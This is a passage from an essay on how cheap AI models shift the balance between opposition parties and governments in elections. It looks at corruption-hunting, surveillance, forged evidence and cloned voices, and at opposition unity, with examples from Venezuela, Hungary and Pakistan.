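Oppositions seem to have rarely used AI in similar ways in the 2025 and 2026 elections. Feldstein and Joshi credit Orbán's defeat partly to people who exposed corruption and opened channels outside the state's media. But reporters and a police captain produced the most damaging revelations about the operation against Tisza, and Tisza supporters' best-known AI material was a set of joke pictures.

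AI may become more useful for exposing corruption, because it takes a lot of reading. One person reading 200 government contracts a day would take 40 working years to read two million. If AI agents picked out the 2,000 most unusual, a small newsroom could check them in a few weeks. The government can respond by publishing fewer contracts. An outlet that prints even one false accusation also risks a libel suit.

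### Who gains more as tools get cheaper

Opposition parties can now get AI models nearly as good as the best. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap may be larger in practice, because *How far behind are open models?* found that downloadable models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions.

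A gap of a few months matters little for translating a leaflet or reading a result sheet. A party that runs a model on its own computers can also keep its questions private. The largest models need expensive servers, so a poor party may have to use a smaller one.

Governments can download the same models, and they also control population registers, telecom networks and often the courts. Suppose translating and filming a campaign in six languages once cost $200,000, analysing everyone's telephone and bank records cost $20 million, and AI cuts both costs by 99%. An opposition party can now afford the campaign, which the government could always pay for. But only the government can make banks and telephone companies hand over their records, so only it benefits from cheaper analysis. AI would then narrow the gap in campaigning and widen it in surveillance. The effect on surveillance is probably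 larger where judges approve every request for data, which fits Carrozza and colleagues' view that AI does more to help than to hinder governments that are becoming more autocratic.

Dragu and Lupu's contrast between face recognition and WhatsApp suggests a broader rule, that tools for identifying people favour the state while tools for exposing facts favour its challengers. Identifying people requires the registers and cameras that the state owns, but a few authentic documents can be enough to expose a minister. Reporters can also drop every doubtful case because they don't have to find all the corruption, whereas police who want to prevent a movement must find most of its organizers.

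In 2020, opponents of the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, showed that face recognition could identify masked riot police, but his forces stayed loyal. Governments can expose their opponents too, as Polish state television did by broadcasting an opposition campaign manager's hacked messages.

Challengers who expose corruption or fraud also depend on voters, judges or officers to act on the proof, whereas police who have identified an organizer can arrest him the same evening. Exposure should therefore help challengers most before an election with an honest count, when voters can act on what they learn, and least after a stolen one.

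### Forged evidence and leaked lists

Better forgeries make it easier for a government to dismiss real evidence. Venezuela's government called the opposition's tally sheets fakes without offering proof. Maduro said González should answer for publishing them, but Caracas Chronicles' *Debunking Chavista Allegations Against the Opposition's Proof of Electoral Victory* (2024) points out that Maduro's own party put its witnesses' sheets online in 2013.

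The Carter Center rejected the forgery charge partly because the photographs of the sheets varied in quality, as they would if thousands of people had taken them with their own phones. AI can now imitate that variety. The security paper, signatures and digital codes on the sheets were stronger evidence, and an opposition in a country without such codes would find the charge harder to answer. The government could also slip forged sheets into the opposition's collection and then reveal them to discredit the rest. Having two witnesses photograph each sheet separately would make this harder.

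Cloned voices create a similar problem. Once Khan's supporters were used to an imitation of his voice, a forger could have used the same software to tell them to stay at home. In Hungary, the joke pictures helped Magyar by making any later sex tape look doubtful, but the same doubt would also protect a minister recorded taking a bribe.

Opposition parties also endanger their supporters when they gather names in one place. Venezuela's neighbourhood groups registered on the opposition's online platform. The published tally sheets carried the signatures of witnesses and polling staff, which the opposition could not hide without weakening its proof. In Hungary, the leak from Tisza's app exposed data on about 200,000 users. A government could use AI to search state records for the people on such a list, just as it could for election observers.

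An opposition party can reduce the risk of its voter lists leaking by leaving them with local groups and deleting them after the vote. But an AI system then has less data to use in choosing which voters to visit, so the party gains less from AI than one that keeps all its data, at least until that data leaks.

### Unity and a credible leader

For two decades, Venezuela's opposition was split between politicians who wanted to contest elections and others who preferred boycotts, protests and foreign pressure. *Voting under Autocracy* attributes the opposition's success in 2024 largely to the end of this dispute. The primary let the parties settle on one candidate and drew in hardliners who had dismissed elections. Machado, a former hardliner herself, softened her language and promised better living conditions and the return of relatives who had emigrated. The share of Venezuelans who thought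 elections were the best path to change rose from 63.6% in October 2023 to 82.6% in July 2024.

AI could have analysed polls to find the strongest candidate, but the other politicians would still have had to accept losing. When the authorities barred Machado, she had to give up her place on the ballot to a man few voters had known a few months earlier. Millions voted for him largely because they trusted her. Khan's cloned voice worked for much the same reason. Few Pakistanis would have listened if the software had read the speech in an unknown politician's voice.
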